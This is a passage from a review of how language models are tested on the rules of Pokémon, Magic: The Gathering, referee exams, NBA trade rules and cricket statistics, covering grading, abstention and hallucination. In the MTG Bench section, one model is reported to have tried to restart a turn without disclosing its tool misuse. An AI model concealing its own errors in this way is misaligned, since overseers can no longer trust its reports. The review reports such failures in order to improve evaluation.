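In the main tournament, the fuller version's estimated advantage was equivalent to winning about 51.5% of battles against the basic one, which was not statistically significant. In a separate tournament with 500 battles per pairing, the fuller version was significantly better. Zhuo and colleagues suggest that the results differ because of chance or because the main tournament's statistical test corrected for more comparisons. The information probably helped a little, but because the model received the damage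 ranges together with other details, the experiment cannot show how much the calculator contributed or how well the model could have estimated damage itself.

### What current models can recall

The clearest recent evidence comes from *GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which includes questions about how to progress through two official games, Pokémon Red and Pokémon Crystal, and two fan-made ones, Pokémon Brown and Pokémon Prism. Frontier models correctly answered nearly all the questions on the official games but fewer than 30% of those on the fan-made ones.

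Some of the facts are arbitrary. In Pokémon Red, thirsty guards block the way into Saffron City until the player gives them a drink bought from a vending machine on the roof of a department store in another city. GPT-5 knew this without playing. The main reason for the gap is probably that people have described the official games in great detail online and written very little about the fan-made ones.

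These questions are about places and events, though, and any walkthrough states the answers. Nobody has written down most possible damage figures, so a near-perfect score on the story doesn't show that a model can calculate them. The accuracy figures also don't show how often the models admitted they didn't know the fan-made games rather than inventing a route through them. Obscure fan-made games would be good for testing abstention, because the questions have real answers that a model is unlikely to have learned.

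Ashok and colleagues also had Gemini 3.6 Flash play Pokémon Red and Pokémon Brown. On the first screen of Pokémon Red, it correctly planned to trigger a scene with Professor Oak by walking out of town, though nothing on the screen indicated that this would work. It got its first Pokémon, won a battle and reached the next city. It then got stuck because it forgot that it already had a first Pokémon and kept trying to choose another. In Pokémon Brown, it didn't try to leave the starting town in its first 100 steps and never got a Pokémon.

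On a separate set of 500 short tasks across ten games, Gemini 3.6 Flash had the highest average success rate, at 49.3%. The tasks include fishing for a Pokémon and unlocking a door. The models often failed because they misjudged what was on the screen or where their character stood, and only sometimes because they didn't know a rule.

### What battles reveal

Karten and colleagues describe a 2025 competition that drew more than 100 teams. It had one track for battles on a modified Showdown server and another for racing through the start of Pokémon Emerald. Neither included a closed-book test. The leading entries in the battle track used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through practice, or searched through possible moves. Language models did worse, partly because they sometimes ran out of time, which made them lose or fall back on simpler methods.

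The organisers' own experiments show that a model can win more often without itself knowing more about Pokémon. On its own, Gemma3-1B, a small open model from Google, had an expected 29% chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent. With a harness, meaning software around the model that describes the situation, looks ahead and supplies statistics on how people play, its expected chance rose to 53%.

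In the race, access to a wiki could lower a model's performance because it retrieved contradictory statements or applied advice meant for a different version of the game. In battles, some Qwen models kept recalculating damage and rechecking basic facts, such as how effective Water is against Fire, while their time ran out. They might well have answered questions about these facts correctly on a closed-book test, and also asking for their confidence could show whether they doubted their answers or merely had a habit of checking.

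Karten and colleagues argue that if models had seen extensive Pokémon data in training, small models would have learned it too, and the gap between small and large models would be narrower. But Gemini 3 Flash scored 71% without a harness, far above Gemma3-1B, so they attribute the gap to reasoning. The argument is weak because small models generally retain fewer facts from the same text. Ashok and colleagues found near-perfect recall, which also makes it hard to believe that large models had seen little about Pokémon.

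In *Large Language Models as Pokémon Battle Agents*, Jain, Jain and colleagues (2025) tried to observe models' knowledge of types during battles. They built a simplified game and measured how often models chose moves that suited the opponent's type. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 78% of its decisions and won 62% of its battles. Some of the other 22% may have been good choices, because a move with a power of 90 and no type advantage does more damage than a move with a power of 40 and double effectiveness, other things being equal. The 78% therefore reflects playing style as well as knowledge, so it can't be compared with GPT-4's 81% on the type chart.

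### A hobbyist test on Dark Souls

*Dark Souls Fact Recall* (2026) is a small website that ranks ten open models on their knowledge of Dark Souls, an action game known for its difficulty and obscure story. Scores range from 22.9% to 96%. Surprisingly, Mistral Small 3.2, which has 24 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), came second, ahead of models many times its size, including two others from Mistral.

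| Model | Parameters | Bosses | Areas | Characters | Items | Lore | Mechanics | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 93% | 97% | 97% | 94% | 100% | 95% | 96% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 24 billion | 50% | 37% | 91% | 89% | 100% | 95% | 76% |
| Devstral 2 | 123 billion | 67% | 53% | 54% | 57% | 92% | 65% | 63.4% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 billion | 57% | 47% | 51% | 29% | 92% | 60% | 53.7% |
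| Ministral 14B | 14 billion | 20% | 30% | 20% | 23% | 24% | 20% | 22.9% |

Mistral Small did worse than both of its larger relatives on bosses and areas, then scored almost perfectly on everything else. Different training data could explain this, but it is hard to see why a model would learn the characters and items so well and miss the bosses. A change in the marking partway through would produce the same pattern. The site doesn't explain how the answers were marked, so neither can be ruled out.

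How answers are marked matters because many have several parts. One question asks what happens after the player frees a knight called Lautrec and rings two bells. The expected answer includes a murder, its effect on a resting place, and how the player can undo the damage. A model that mentions only the murder has answered reasonably well, but the site gives no rule for partial credit.

The site doesn't give the number of questions either. All ten totals are consistent with a maximum of 175 points, and the category scores fit maximums of 30, 30, 35, 35, 25 and 20. These are all multiples of five, so the test may consist of 35 questions worth five points each, with only four on mechanics. On a test of that size, Mistral Small's lead of nearly 13 points over Devstral 2 could easily be due to chance. The site reports no repeat runs that would show how much the scores vary.

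Even so, chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 96% and 22.9%, and Kimi K2.5 was strong in every category. The test is reasonable evidence that some open models can recall a great deal about one popular game and that others recall far less. It can't isolate the effect of model size, because the models also differ in training data and design. It also tests little knowledge of exact mechanics. The sample question in the mechanics category asks what "kindling" a bonfire does, which a player can read in any guide. The site has no data on the models' confidence or on whether they abstained.

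### Damage figures and confidence

A brief search found no test of frontier models on damage figures that also records their confidence or abstentions. The results on story questions and type relations are no substitute, because neither kind of question tests the whole damage formula.

Zhuo and colleagues nearly had the setup needed. Their program calculated the damage range of every move available to the model, but it put these ranges in the prompt. If they had first asked the model for each range and its confidence, in a separate conversation, they would have had several test items per turn. Karten and colleagues have released more than 4 million battle records reconstructed from human games, so a tester could also draw situations from real play and check whether models know the common ones better than the rare ones.

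## Can models work out how cards interact?

A model that has learned the steps of Pokémon's damage formula can apply them to any creature. Magic: The Gathering has no such formula, because each card has its own rules text. The result depends on how all the texts in play combine, so a player who knows what every card does can still get it wrong.

*UrzaGPT* (Bertram, 2025), a study of how language models choose cards, reports that 29,084 cards are legal in Vintage, a format that allows nearly every card ever printed. Those cards make about 423 million pairs, compared with 324 in the type chart. Most pairs do nothing unusual together, but there is no official list of the ones that do. The general rules alone filled 292 pages in June 2024, according to MTG Wiki's *Comprehensive Rules*.

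*Magic: The Gathering is Turing Complete* (2019) shows that players can arrange cards so that the game carries out any computation a computer can, so no program can work out how every possible position will end. This limit doesn't affect a question about a single attack, where the rules determine the exact answer.

### One attack and its variations

A Magic creature has two numbers, power (the damage it deals) and toughness (the damage that kills it). If a 6/6 creature attacks and the defending player blocks with a 5/5, the blocker normally takes all the damage and the player takes none.

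If the attacker has an ability called trample, then under rule 702.19b the attacking player must first assign lethal damage to the blocker and may assign the rest to the defending player. Lethal damage for an unhurt 5/5 is 5, so 1 point can go to the defending player.

Now suppose the attacker also has deathtouch, which means any damage it deals to a creature kills that creature. The trample rule doesn't mention deathtouch, but under rule 702.2c, any nonzero damage from a creature with deathtouch counts as lethal when players check whether a division of damage is allowed. The attacking player can therefore assign 1 point to the blocker and 5 to the defending player. Both rules appear in *702) Keyword Abilities*, a copy of that part of the rules.

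Two more abilities produce variations. Double strike makes a creature deal its damage twice, and protection from a colour prevents all damage from sources of that colour.

| Abilities of the 6/6 attacker | Ability of the 5/5 blocker | Most damage the player can take |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 |
| Trample | None | 1 |
| Trample, deathtouch | None | 5 |
| Trample, double strike | None | 7 |
| Trample, double strike | Protection from the attacker's colour | 2 |
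| Trample, deathtouch, double strike | None | 11 |

In the fourth row, the first strike deals 5 damage to the blocker and 1 to the player. The blocker dies, so all 6 points of the second strike go to the player. In the fifth row, the blocker survives because protection prevents the damage to it. Under rule 702.19b, players ignore effects that would change the damage actually dealt, so the attacker still has to assign 5 points to the blocker on each strike, and the player takes 1 point each time.

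The question must ask for the most damage, because the attacking player may always assign more to the blocker. Wrong answers can also suggest which rule the model got wrong. For trample with deathtouch, a model that answers 1 probably did not apply rule 702.2c, while one that answers 6 may be treating trample as ignoring blockers altogether.

A correct answer of 5 is less informative, because MTG Wiki's *Trample* states that 1 point per blocker is enough for a creature with both abilities, and a model could have memorised this. The rows with three abilities are better evidence that a model can combine rules. Questions that ask for rule numbers need to give a date, since the rule about a trampling attacker whose blocker has gone is 702.19c in the older copy and 702.19d in the September 2025 edition.

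### Who wrote the answers in MTG-Eval?

Testers can download such items instead of writing them. *MTG-Eval* is a public dataset with three kinds of questions and answers about Magic, 80,032 in total.

| Kind | Items | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Card descriptions | 26,702 | The rule text on the cards |
| Rules questions | 27,104 | Official rulings |
| Card interactions | 26,226 | Descriptions in Commander Spellbook, a database of card combinations |

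It is unclear how much of this a language model wrote. The dataset's description calls all the pairs synthetic, but it also describes the card texts and rulings as "reformatted". It names no model and reports no checks. A simple template can turn a card's text into the answer to "What does this card do?", but each ruling is a statement that needed its own question. Writing 27,104 questions at two minutes each would take a person about 900 hours, so a model probably wrote most of them.

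This matters most for the answers. An answer that repeats an official ruling word for word is as reliable as the ruling, but a paraphrase can lose a condition. Magic rulings often depend on a single word. If the error rate were the 2.8% that Bang and colleagues found when a model drew answers from Wikipedia, about 760 of the rules questions would have wrong answers.

The interaction items are the weakest as ground truth because their source, Commander Spellbook, isn't official. It lists combinations that work but not ones that fail. A tester can't assume that a missing combination fails, because it may be one that nobody has submitted. A test of whether combinations work, drawn only from this database, would give full marks to a model that always answers yes.

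The name MTG-Eval is also a little misleading, since most of the dataset is for training. It has 76,011 training items and 4,001 test items, and its maker has used it to train a model called MTG-Llama. Only a third of the items concern combinations of cards, so an average over the whole set would mostly measure whether a model can recite card texts and rulings. Testers should therefore report scores for the three kinds of item separately. MTG-Eval is currently more useful as a source of questions for an expert to check than as an answer key.

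### Quizzes by tournament judges

Judges, who settle rules disputes at Magic tournaments, write far fewer questions but much better ones. Magic Judges' *A Rules Quiz For Magic* (2025), published on 1 October, has 25 questions about a Spider-Man card set. Magic Judges' *A Rules Quiz for Magic* (2026), published on 4 March, has 20 about a Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles set. Both follow the style of judges' exams, and their answers cite the rules by number.

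The conventions suit an audit well. Each question includes the current wording of its cards, so a model doesn't have to remember them. Anything a scenario leaves out is either absent or irrelevant, which is effectively a closed-world assumption. The players' actions can be assumed legal unless one of the options begins "This can't happen as described", which lets the judges include questions with a false premise without revealing that the premise is false.

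One question in the Spider-Man quiz involves the text of several cards in a single attack. Arnold attacks with three creatures. The first is a vehicle with a counter on it, and nobody blocks it. The second is a 6/6 vehicle with trample, and a cat with deathtouch blocks it. The third is a robot with an ability that lets Arnold draw a card whenever one of his modified creatures damages the other player. A creature is modified if, for example, it has a counter or equipment on it. The vehicle with trample also carries equipment that lets Arnold draw a card for each modified creature he controls when that vehicle damages a player.

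Arnold draws either one card or three. The unblocked vehicle gives him one. If he lets some trample damage through, the robot's ability and the equipment's ability each give him one more. The equipment gives only one because the game counts his modified creatures when the ability takes effect, and by then the robot and the trampling vehicle are dead. A model that counted the creatures when the damage was dealt would get a higher number.

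Even this source contains a slip. In the printed explanation, Arnold assigns 2 damage to the cat and divides the remaining 4, but the quiz's card text gives the cat a toughness of 3, so he should assign 3 and divide the remaining 3. The answer is still right because some damage is left over either way, but a tester who graded models' reasoning against the explanation would penalise a correct calculation.

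Random guessing gets one question in five right when there are five options and one correct answer. Some questions allow one or more correct options and give no partial credit, which leaves 31 possible selections and makes a lucky guess unlikely. The main weakness is that the two quizzes together have only 45 questions. A model that scored 70% on them would have a 95% confidence interval of about 13 points either way. Under the favourable assumptions used earlier, detecting a 5-point difference between two models took about 470 shared items, or some 20 quizzes of this size.

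A brief search found no test of language models on these quizzes. The closest is *Yugioh Judge RC-1 Exam* (2026), from a website that runs a rules assistant for Yu-Gi-Oh!, another card game. The assistant, built on the open model gemma-4-31b-it, took a 20-question judge exam in July 2026 and got 10 right, below the 70% pass mark. An answer counted only if both it and its reasoning were correct and the two agreed. The same model graded the answers, so it could have missed its own errors. With only 20 questions, the 95% interval runs from about 30% to 70%, so little can be concluded beyond the assistant not being ready to judge tournaments.

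### Does the model need to see the card?

The quizzes supply card texts, but a closed-book test could give only the names. Whether such a test is fair depends on how many card texts the model has memorized.

Bertram has some evidence on this from drafting, in which players build decks by repeatedly choosing one card from a pack and passing on the rest. He showed models the current pack and the cards a human player had already taken, then checked whether they picked the same card as the human. GPT-4o matched the human 43% of the time when it saw only card names and 38% when it saw the full card texts. Random picks would match about 22% of the time.

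Bertram concludes that GPT-4o already knew the cards and that the extra text hindered it. GPT-4o may have known the cards, but each figure comes from only 100 picks, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance. Matching a human's pick also doesn't show that a model knows the rules. Training on a million recorded picks raised the small model Llama-3-8B's agreement with human picks from 13% to 66%, and most of that gain could come from imitating what players like.

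A direct question gives clearer evidence. Bertram asked about Banishing Slash, a card from a 2022 set, without supplying its text. GPT-4o gave the card's cost, type and whole effect. The card destroys an artifact, an enchantment or a tapped creature (one turned sideways, usually because it attacked), and the player gets a 2/2 Samurai if they control both an artifact and an enchantment. Llama-3-8B replied that it couldn't find any information on the card and that the card might not exist.

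This single example shows that a large model can reproduce a card's text from its name, but not how often it does. Llama's reply is better than it looks because it correctly states that the model had no information about the card. But it also wrongly suggests that the card might not exist, and adds several paragraphs of general advice on evaluating cards. A proper test would give each model the names of a few thousand cards, old and new, famous and obscure, with some invented names mixed in. The reference text is free, and marking is easy because each condition in a card's text is either in the reply or missing from it.

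### Playing with and without a rules engine

Most work on language models and Magic has them play, and the two benchmarks below handle the rules in opposite ways.

In mage-bench, a model can choose only among actions that the XMage engine allows, so the benchmark can't show whether it would have broken a rule. The benchmark turns match results into Elo ratings, which rise after a win and fall after a loss. A low rating may come from misreading a card or equally from attacking at the wrong moment.

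The ratings are also very uncertain. GregorStocks's *LLM Benchmark Results* reports 214 games among 36 models for the second season. Claude Opus 4.6 led with 1,747 points, followed by GPT-5.2 with 1,737. A 10-point gap means the leader should win about 51.4% of games between them. If all the games were one against one, each model averaged about a dozen, which is far too few to detect such a small advantage.

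mage-bench could still be turned into a test of rules knowledge. Before each attack, the tester would ask the model how much damage every creature and player is going to take, then let the engine resolve the attack and compare the numbers. This would cost little more than the games themselves.

MTG Auto Deck's *MTG Bench* (2026) uses no engine. The model plays out a turn with tools only for handling the deck, such as drawing a card, putting one back on the bottom, or shuffling, and has to keep track of everything else itself. The benchmark's developer argues that a model clever enough to play Magic well doesn't need an engine. After the turn, GPT-5.5 checks whether it was legal and scores it.

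In June 2026 the scores ranged from 95.4 for GPT-5.5 to 12.8 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Claude Fable 5 got 90.3, but Claude Opus 4.8, from the same company, got only 39.8. An earlier version of Opus had led mage-bench's ratings. The comparison is imperfect because the versions differ, but it fits the idea that winning inside an engine and following the rules without one are separate skills.

Three of the published failures show what kind of errors turn up:

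- Claude Opus 4.8 put a card back into the deck when it shouldn't have, then reported the mistake itself.
- GPT-5.5 forgot to return cards to the deck after using discover, an ability that sets cards aside while searching for one to play. It also reported this.
- Claude Fable 5 misused a tool and tried to restart the turn without mentioning it. The check afterwards caught this.

None of these clearly involves a rule the model didn't know. GPT-5.5 could recognise its omission, so it presumably knew the rule and lost track of the cards. A single score for the turn combines errors in tracking cards with misunderstandings of the rules. It also doesn't show whether the model admitted a mistake or concealed it, which an audit of honesty would need to record separately.

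The bigger problem is that GPT-5.5 is both the judge and the top scorer. If it misunderstands a rule, it will probably break that rule when playing and then approve the illegal play when judging. The developer found models much better at checking a turn than at playing one, which makes this more reasonable, but gives no figures for how often the judge is wrong. Replaying each turn in XMage would provide an independent check. Oddly, GPT-5.4 nano also beat the larger GPT-5.4 mini by 68.2 to 60.1, though this may be noise.

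### What a rulebook changes

When a model gets an interaction wrong, it may have lacked the rule or failed to apply it. The best evidence on how to tell these apart comes from board games. *LLMs as Rules Oracles* (Peper, Gandra and colleagues, 2026) presents LudoBench, a set of 638 questions about pictures of five games. The games' rulebooks range from 4 pages for Kingdomino to 44 for Pax Renaissance.

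The questions come at three levels. In Kingdomino, where players build a landscape from tiles, a first-level question might be how many crowns are in the picture, which can be answered without knowing the rules. A second-level question is how many points the landscape scores, and a third-level question is which new tile would add the most points. Two experts wrote the questions and answers, and three hobbyists then answered the questions independently with the rulebook at hand.

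| Level | Questions | Average of nine models | Hobbyists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the scene | 200 | 63% | 96.7% |
| Applying the rules | 200 | 36% | 89.1% |
| Short planning | 238 | 8% | 82.2% |

The best model scored about 76% on reading the scene, but none reached 13% on planning. The nine models tested included GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were new in late 2025, so current models may well do better. On the planning questions, only 87.2% of the experts' original answers were still judged correct after comparison with the hobbyists', and the researchers corrected the rest before testing any model. Scoring requires an exact match, so a response that the board is unreadable gets the same score as an invented answer.

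Peper and colleagues asked every question with no rulebook, with the rulebook's text, and with images of its pages. The text helped every model, but by less than 7 percentage points. These gains are averaged over all the questions, including those on reading the scene, for which rules are irrelevant. If the whole gain came from the other two levels, the largest gain on those levels would be about 10 points. Page images helped the GPT models but made some of the Gemini models worse, even though the images contain the same text and the diagrams.

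A closer analysis of 30 Pax Renaissance questions from the second level shows where the errors came from. For each answer, the researchers recorded whether GPT-4o had found the relevant rule and whether its answer was correct. Their percentages and counts give this breakdown:

| Rulebook | Had the rule, right answer | Had the rule, wrong answer | Lacked the rule, right answer | Lacked the rule, wrong answer |
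|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 5 | 3 | 21 |
| Text | 14 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Page images | 15 | 12 | 0 | 3 |

Without a rulebook, GPT-4o answered 4 of 30 cases correctly. It lacked the relevant rule in 21 of its 26 wrong answers and in 3 of its 4 correct ones, which may have been luck. Giving it the rulebook's text raised its correct answers to 16, so missing knowledge had been the main obstacle. It had the right rule in 8 of the 14 answers that were still wrong. With page images, it had the rule in 27 of the 30 cases but still got 12 of those wrong.

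Thirty questions about one difficult game is a small sample, and GPT-4o was an old model by 2026. "Failed application" also includes errors in reading the picture, which are not failures to apply a rule. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that certain tokens were blue pawns on the borders between empires, but counted four when the picture showed two. In a Kingdomino case, a model did misapply a rule. It read the board correctly but multiplied crowns by only some of the squares in a connected region, getting 11 points instead of 17.

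Magic questions avoid the first problem because text can describe the whole situation. As with the damage formula, a tester can ask the same question with increasing help, giving only the card names at first, then adding the card texts, then the relevant rules. If a model answers 5 for the 6/6 with trample and deathtouch only after seeing rule 702.2c, it was missing that rule.

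## How well do models know the rules and records of sports?

In cricket, a team that bats second and passes its opponents' score wins by the number of wickets it has left out of ten. A tester can ask how the winning margin is counted (a rule question), what the margin is when a team has lost five wickets as it passes the target (a case question), or what the margin was in a real match, such as England's win over Pakistan in the 2022 T20 World Cup final (a record question). The answer to both the case question and the record question is five wickets. A model can work out the case from the rule, but it cannot work out the result of a match it never learned about.

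All three kinds of question can have exact answers if they name the edition of the rules or the source of the record and leave nothing to the referee's discretion. Questions about tactics, which sports benchmarks often include, usually have no exact answer.

### Early tests

In 2024, Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *SportQA*, collected 70,592 multiple-choice questions and sorted them into three levels.

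| Level | Questions | Content | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21,385 | Facts and history, from existing question sets | 82% |
| 2 | 45,685 | Rules, tactics and history of 35 sports, from Wikipedia | 75% |
| 3 | 3,522 | Scenarios in six sports, written by experts | 47% |

Human experts beat GPT-4 by about 45 percentage points on Level 3, so the scenarios were clearly hard for the model. But the drop from 82% to 47% exaggerates the difference between recalling facts and handling scenarios. Questions on the first two levels have one correct option, while those on Level 3 have one to four. If a reply has to include every correct option and no others, a model that judges each of four options correctly 83% of the time will get about 47% of the questions right. Some Level 3 questions also have several parts, and an error in any part makes the whole answer wrong.

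Level 3 also covers more than rules. One topic is the best technique for a volleyball player facing three blockers in an amateur game, which good coaches could disagree about.

For SPORTU-text, part of the follow-up benchmark *SPORTU*, Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024) drew 900 Level 3 questions at random, labelled each as rules, strategy or scenario, and wrote an explanation for every option. GPT-4o got 71% right, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (68%), Llama 3.1 405B (67%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (64%). Experts score above 90%.

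Asking the models to reason before answering hardly changed their scores. GPT-4o's score rose from 70.8% to 71.0% with five examples and fell from 70.2% to 68.8% with none. One possible reason is that the models were missing facts, which reasoning can't supply. Another is that these models predate the training that made long reasoning useful.

### Referee examinations

Newer models do fairly well on the basics. *Evaluating ChatGPT Accuracy in Answering a Basketball Common Content Knowledge Test*, a conference paper from April 2026, reports scores between 80.6% and 94.4% for five versions of ChatGPT, including GPT-4.5 and o3. The differences between versions were not significant. The lowest and highest scores match 29 and 34 correct answers out of 36, so the test was probably short.

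Referee examinations are harder, and they suit an audit better because their authors wrote them for people who have to apply the rules. Meng, Song and colleagues (2026), in *SoccerRef-Agents*, gave six models 1,218 football questions, closed-book:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 65.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 56.6% |
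| Qwen3-VL-8B | 46.9% |

Surprisingly, the oldest of the six models scored highest. It may know more about refereeing, but the choice of questions makes the scores hard to interpret. About 90% of the questions come from exams for American high school referees, set between 2013 and 2025. American high schools have their own football rules, under which a player who gets a yellow card must leave the field but may be replaced by a substitute. Under the international Laws of the Game, the player stays on. Unless the question makes clear which rules apply, a model that correctly follows the Laws will lose marks wherever the two sets of rules differ.

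The same problem affects the test of whether supplying the rules helps. Meng and colleagues built a system that looks up passages in the 2025/26 Laws of the Game. It scored 79.9%, about 2 points more than GPT-4o alone, a gain small enough to be due to chance. The result is also weak evidence of how much the right rulebook would help, because the system used the wrong one for most of the questions.

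Multiple-choice marking can also hide hallucinations, because a model can choose the right option and still give a false account of the rules. Three referees certified by the Chinese Football Association read GPT-4o's explanations for a sample of questions and noted that it often invented plausible regulations. The paper doesn't give a count.

*RefereeBench* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes 2,684 examination questions from 11 sports. Gemini 3 Flash got 69.3% right and Qwen3-VL-8B got 53.7%. Gemini did best on the rules (70.5%) and worse on signals and positioning (61.1%) and on managing players and match situations (58.4%), though the last category has only 101 questions. Gemini 3 Flash also translated the questions that weren't in English, which might have helped it slightly. As in the football test, the only measure is accuracy, so a model gets no credit for declining to answer.

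### Fouls that never happened

In the main part of the same benchmark, models judge 925 video clips. The best models got about 60% of the questions right, and GPT-5 got 55%. These scores depend on both knowing the rules and seeing what happened, so they can't be compared with the examination scores.

The researchers added 20 clips of normal play per sport and checked how often models found fouls in them.

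| Question about a clip with no foul | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a foul? | 37.7% wrong | 12.7% wrong |
| Which type of foul is it? ("No foul" is an option) | 63.6% wrong | 41.6% wrong |
| The same, with suggestive wording | 76.8% wrong | 60.4% wrong |

In the original clips, which contain fouls, Gemini correctly reported a foul 74% of the time and Qwen 51%. Gemini's lead here is 23 points, but it also reported false fouls 25 points more often than Qwen. By this rough measure, Gemini was no better than Qwen at telling fouls from fair play and was just more likely to report one. A test with only real fouls would have missed this, so written case questions also need to include legal incidents.

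Testers also tend to discard disputed cases. For *SPORTU*, Xia and colleagues prioritised removing clips on which experts might disagree. For *SportR*, a later set of images and videos, Xia, Ge and colleagues (2025) discarded an example if two annotators couldn't agree. This makes the answer key more reliable, but some of the discarded cases would have made good unanswerable items, because the correct response may be that the footage doesn't settle the matter. A panel of referees would have to confirm that, since two annotators can disagree because one of them is wrong.

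### How RuleArena turns NBA trades into problems

Trade rules in the NBA, the North American basketball league, are a better source of difficult case questions because they rarely depend on judgement. The league caps what each team spends on players' salaries but allows many exceptions, and its agreement with the players runs to 676 pages. *RULEARENA* (Zhou, Hua and colleagues, 2024) builds 216 problems from 54 rules, nearly all from the 2023 agreement.

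Annotators who knew the rules wrote each problem by hand. They invented teams with a payroll and draft picks, and players with an age, a draft year and a contract. They described one or more signings or trades and decided whether all of them were legal. If not, they recorded which transaction broke the rules and which team was responsible. They also listed every rule a person should consider. The teams and players are called Team A, Player B and so on, which stops a model from recognising a real trade.

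Programs compute the answers to the benchmark's problems on airline fees and taxes, but Zhou and colleagues considered the NBA trades too varied for that, so the ground truth there is human judgement. Annotators had to solve a trial batch without a mistake to take part. Still, in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) found an NBA problem whose recorded answer names a team that doesn't appear in the problem as the rule-breaker. A rule had been broken, but no sensible reply could match the recorded team. Their audit looked at selected cases, so it gives no overall error rate.

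The prompt contains all 54 rules, the season's salary cap and the details of the case. The model must either reply that nothing is illegal or name the illegal transaction and the team at fault.

In one case, Team C has a payroll of $140 million, just under the salary cap of $140.588 million. It can use an exception for teams with room under the cap, which allows a first-year salary of up to 5.678% of the cap, or $7.98 million. The model instead used a similar exception for teams without room, which allows 9.12%, or about $12.8 million. This mistake would make a contract with a first-year salary of $10 million look legal when it isn't.

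### Scores with the rules in the prompt

The levels below differ in how many teams, players and transactions a problem involves. The scores are for models that got no worked example.

| Model | Level 1 (81 problems) | Level 2 (89) | Level 3 (46) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 44% | 47% | 24% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 44% | 43% | 30% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38% | 40% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 49% | 30% | 28% |
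| Llama 3.1 70B | 40% | 36% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 26% | 24% |

Level 3 has only 46 problems, so scores there are uncertain by about 12 points either way and the ranking means little. Adding one easy worked example raised every model's Level 1 score except GPT-4o's, which stayed the same. On Level 3, it lowered the scores of five of the six models, and Llama 3.1 405B fell from 28% to 10%.

The problems were still hard for at least some models in 2026. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) reports scores of 44.2% for DeepSeek-V4 and 35.9% for the smaller Qwen3-30B on 156 of the problems. For these scores, the agreement was divided into 195 rules, and the models were given about 14 to 21 that a search had picked out as relevant. Both models did worse when given all 195. With a simpler search that supplied five rules, DeepSeek-V4 got 55.7% of the single-transaction problems right, but only 11.5% (3 of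 26) of those with three or more transactions.

### Which errors dominated?

Zhou and colleagues describe three types of error: overlooking a rule, confusing it with a similar one, and miscalculating. Overlooking rules mattered most in the NBA problems. On Level 1, o1-preview applied 50% of the rules the annotators had listed, and GPT-4o applied 45%. On Level 3, those figures fell to 42% and 29%. Accuracy rose almost in proportion to the share of relevant rules a model applied.

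The rules that models most often overlooked apply only in special circumstances, such as one about contracts for players over 38. Models also often applied irrelevant rules, which made up about a quarter of the rules that o1-preview applied and between 35% and 43% of those that GPT-4o applied. The rules that models misapplied most often tend to have close alternatives, like the two exceptions in Team C's case. Zhou and colleagues couldn't measure miscalculation in these problems because the annotators hadn't written out the steps.

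The figures for overlooked rules are probably too high. GPT-4o judged from each reply which rules the model had applied, so a model that considered a rule without mentioning it would appear to have missed it. Xiao and Cai also found that the list of rule names used in this check omits some of the rules in the answer key, so every model appears to miss those rules, whatever it writes. Neither problem affects the accuracy scores.

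### Asking the same questions closed-book

RuleArena includes the rules in the prompt, so it measures how well a model applies them, not whether it knows them. In principle, a model could get every problem right without ever having encountered the NBA, and it could still fail by overlooking a clause even if it had memorised the whole agreement.

Turning the problems into a closed-book test mainly means deleting the rules. In *SIEVE*, Asawa, Dimakis and Zaharia (2026) gave the hardest problems without the rules to a small model, Qwen3 8B, after teaching it the rules. They generated practice problems, had the model answer them with the relevant rules in view, and then trained it to give the same answers without the rules. The trained model did about as well without the rules as the original had with them, or better. An audit would skip the training and test what the model already knows.

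The question also has to name the 2023 agreement and the season. It must explain RuleArena's main simplification, which merges several official definitions of team salary into one figure. Otherwise, a model that knows the real agreement could reach a different answer and be marked wrong. The tester can leave the salary cap in the question to test only knowledge of the rules, or remove it to test whether the model remembers that figure too.

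As with the damage formula and the Magic questions, testers could find where a model goes wrong by asking each problem with different amounts of help. For example, they could supply only the relevant rules. A model that succeeds with those but fails with all 54 has trouble selecting the right ones. Testers should also report the score for always answering that nothing is illegal, because legal cases are much easier to guess than illegal ones, where the model has to name a transaction and a team.

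A question about a trade can test abstention if it leaves out a fact needed to decide it. *RGDT-Bench* (2026) includes an NBA case that gives Team B's total salary but not Team A's. One model wrote "we can assume Team A's team salary is less than cap" and reached a positive decision. The decision in the answer key is negative, which in effect treats a condition as unmet when the case doesn't establish whether it is met. An audit should instead accept the reply that the decision depends on Team A's salary, if that is true.

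### A cricket test that allowed "no answer"

The most direct test of abstention in sports comes from a company's blog. Corvi's *Measuring LLM Hallucinations in Stats-Rich Domains (Cricket T20)* (2025) took scorecards from CricSheet, a public collection of match data, and turned them into questions about single matches in T20, a short form of cricket. The ten question types include who won the toss, how many runs a team scored and who took the most wickets. A program reads each answer from the scorecard, so the questions take little work to produce. Each model received 100 questions and could reply "no answer" if unsure.

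| Model | Answered | Right | Wrong | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with search | 96 | 88 | 9 | 9.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 27 | 8 | 22.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 37 | 14 | 23 | 62.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5 | 2 | 3 | 60.0% |

The figures for the model with search don't quite add up, but the discrepancy is only an item or two.

GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini had nearly the same coverage, but GPT-4o mini was wrong almost three times as often. GPT-5 may have been better at judging which results it knew, or it may have known more of them. Asking for a best guess after each "no answer" would have helped distinguish these explanations. GPT-5 mini's caution kept its wrong answers to three, but it was right only twice. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, it would score −1 and GPT-5 would score 19.

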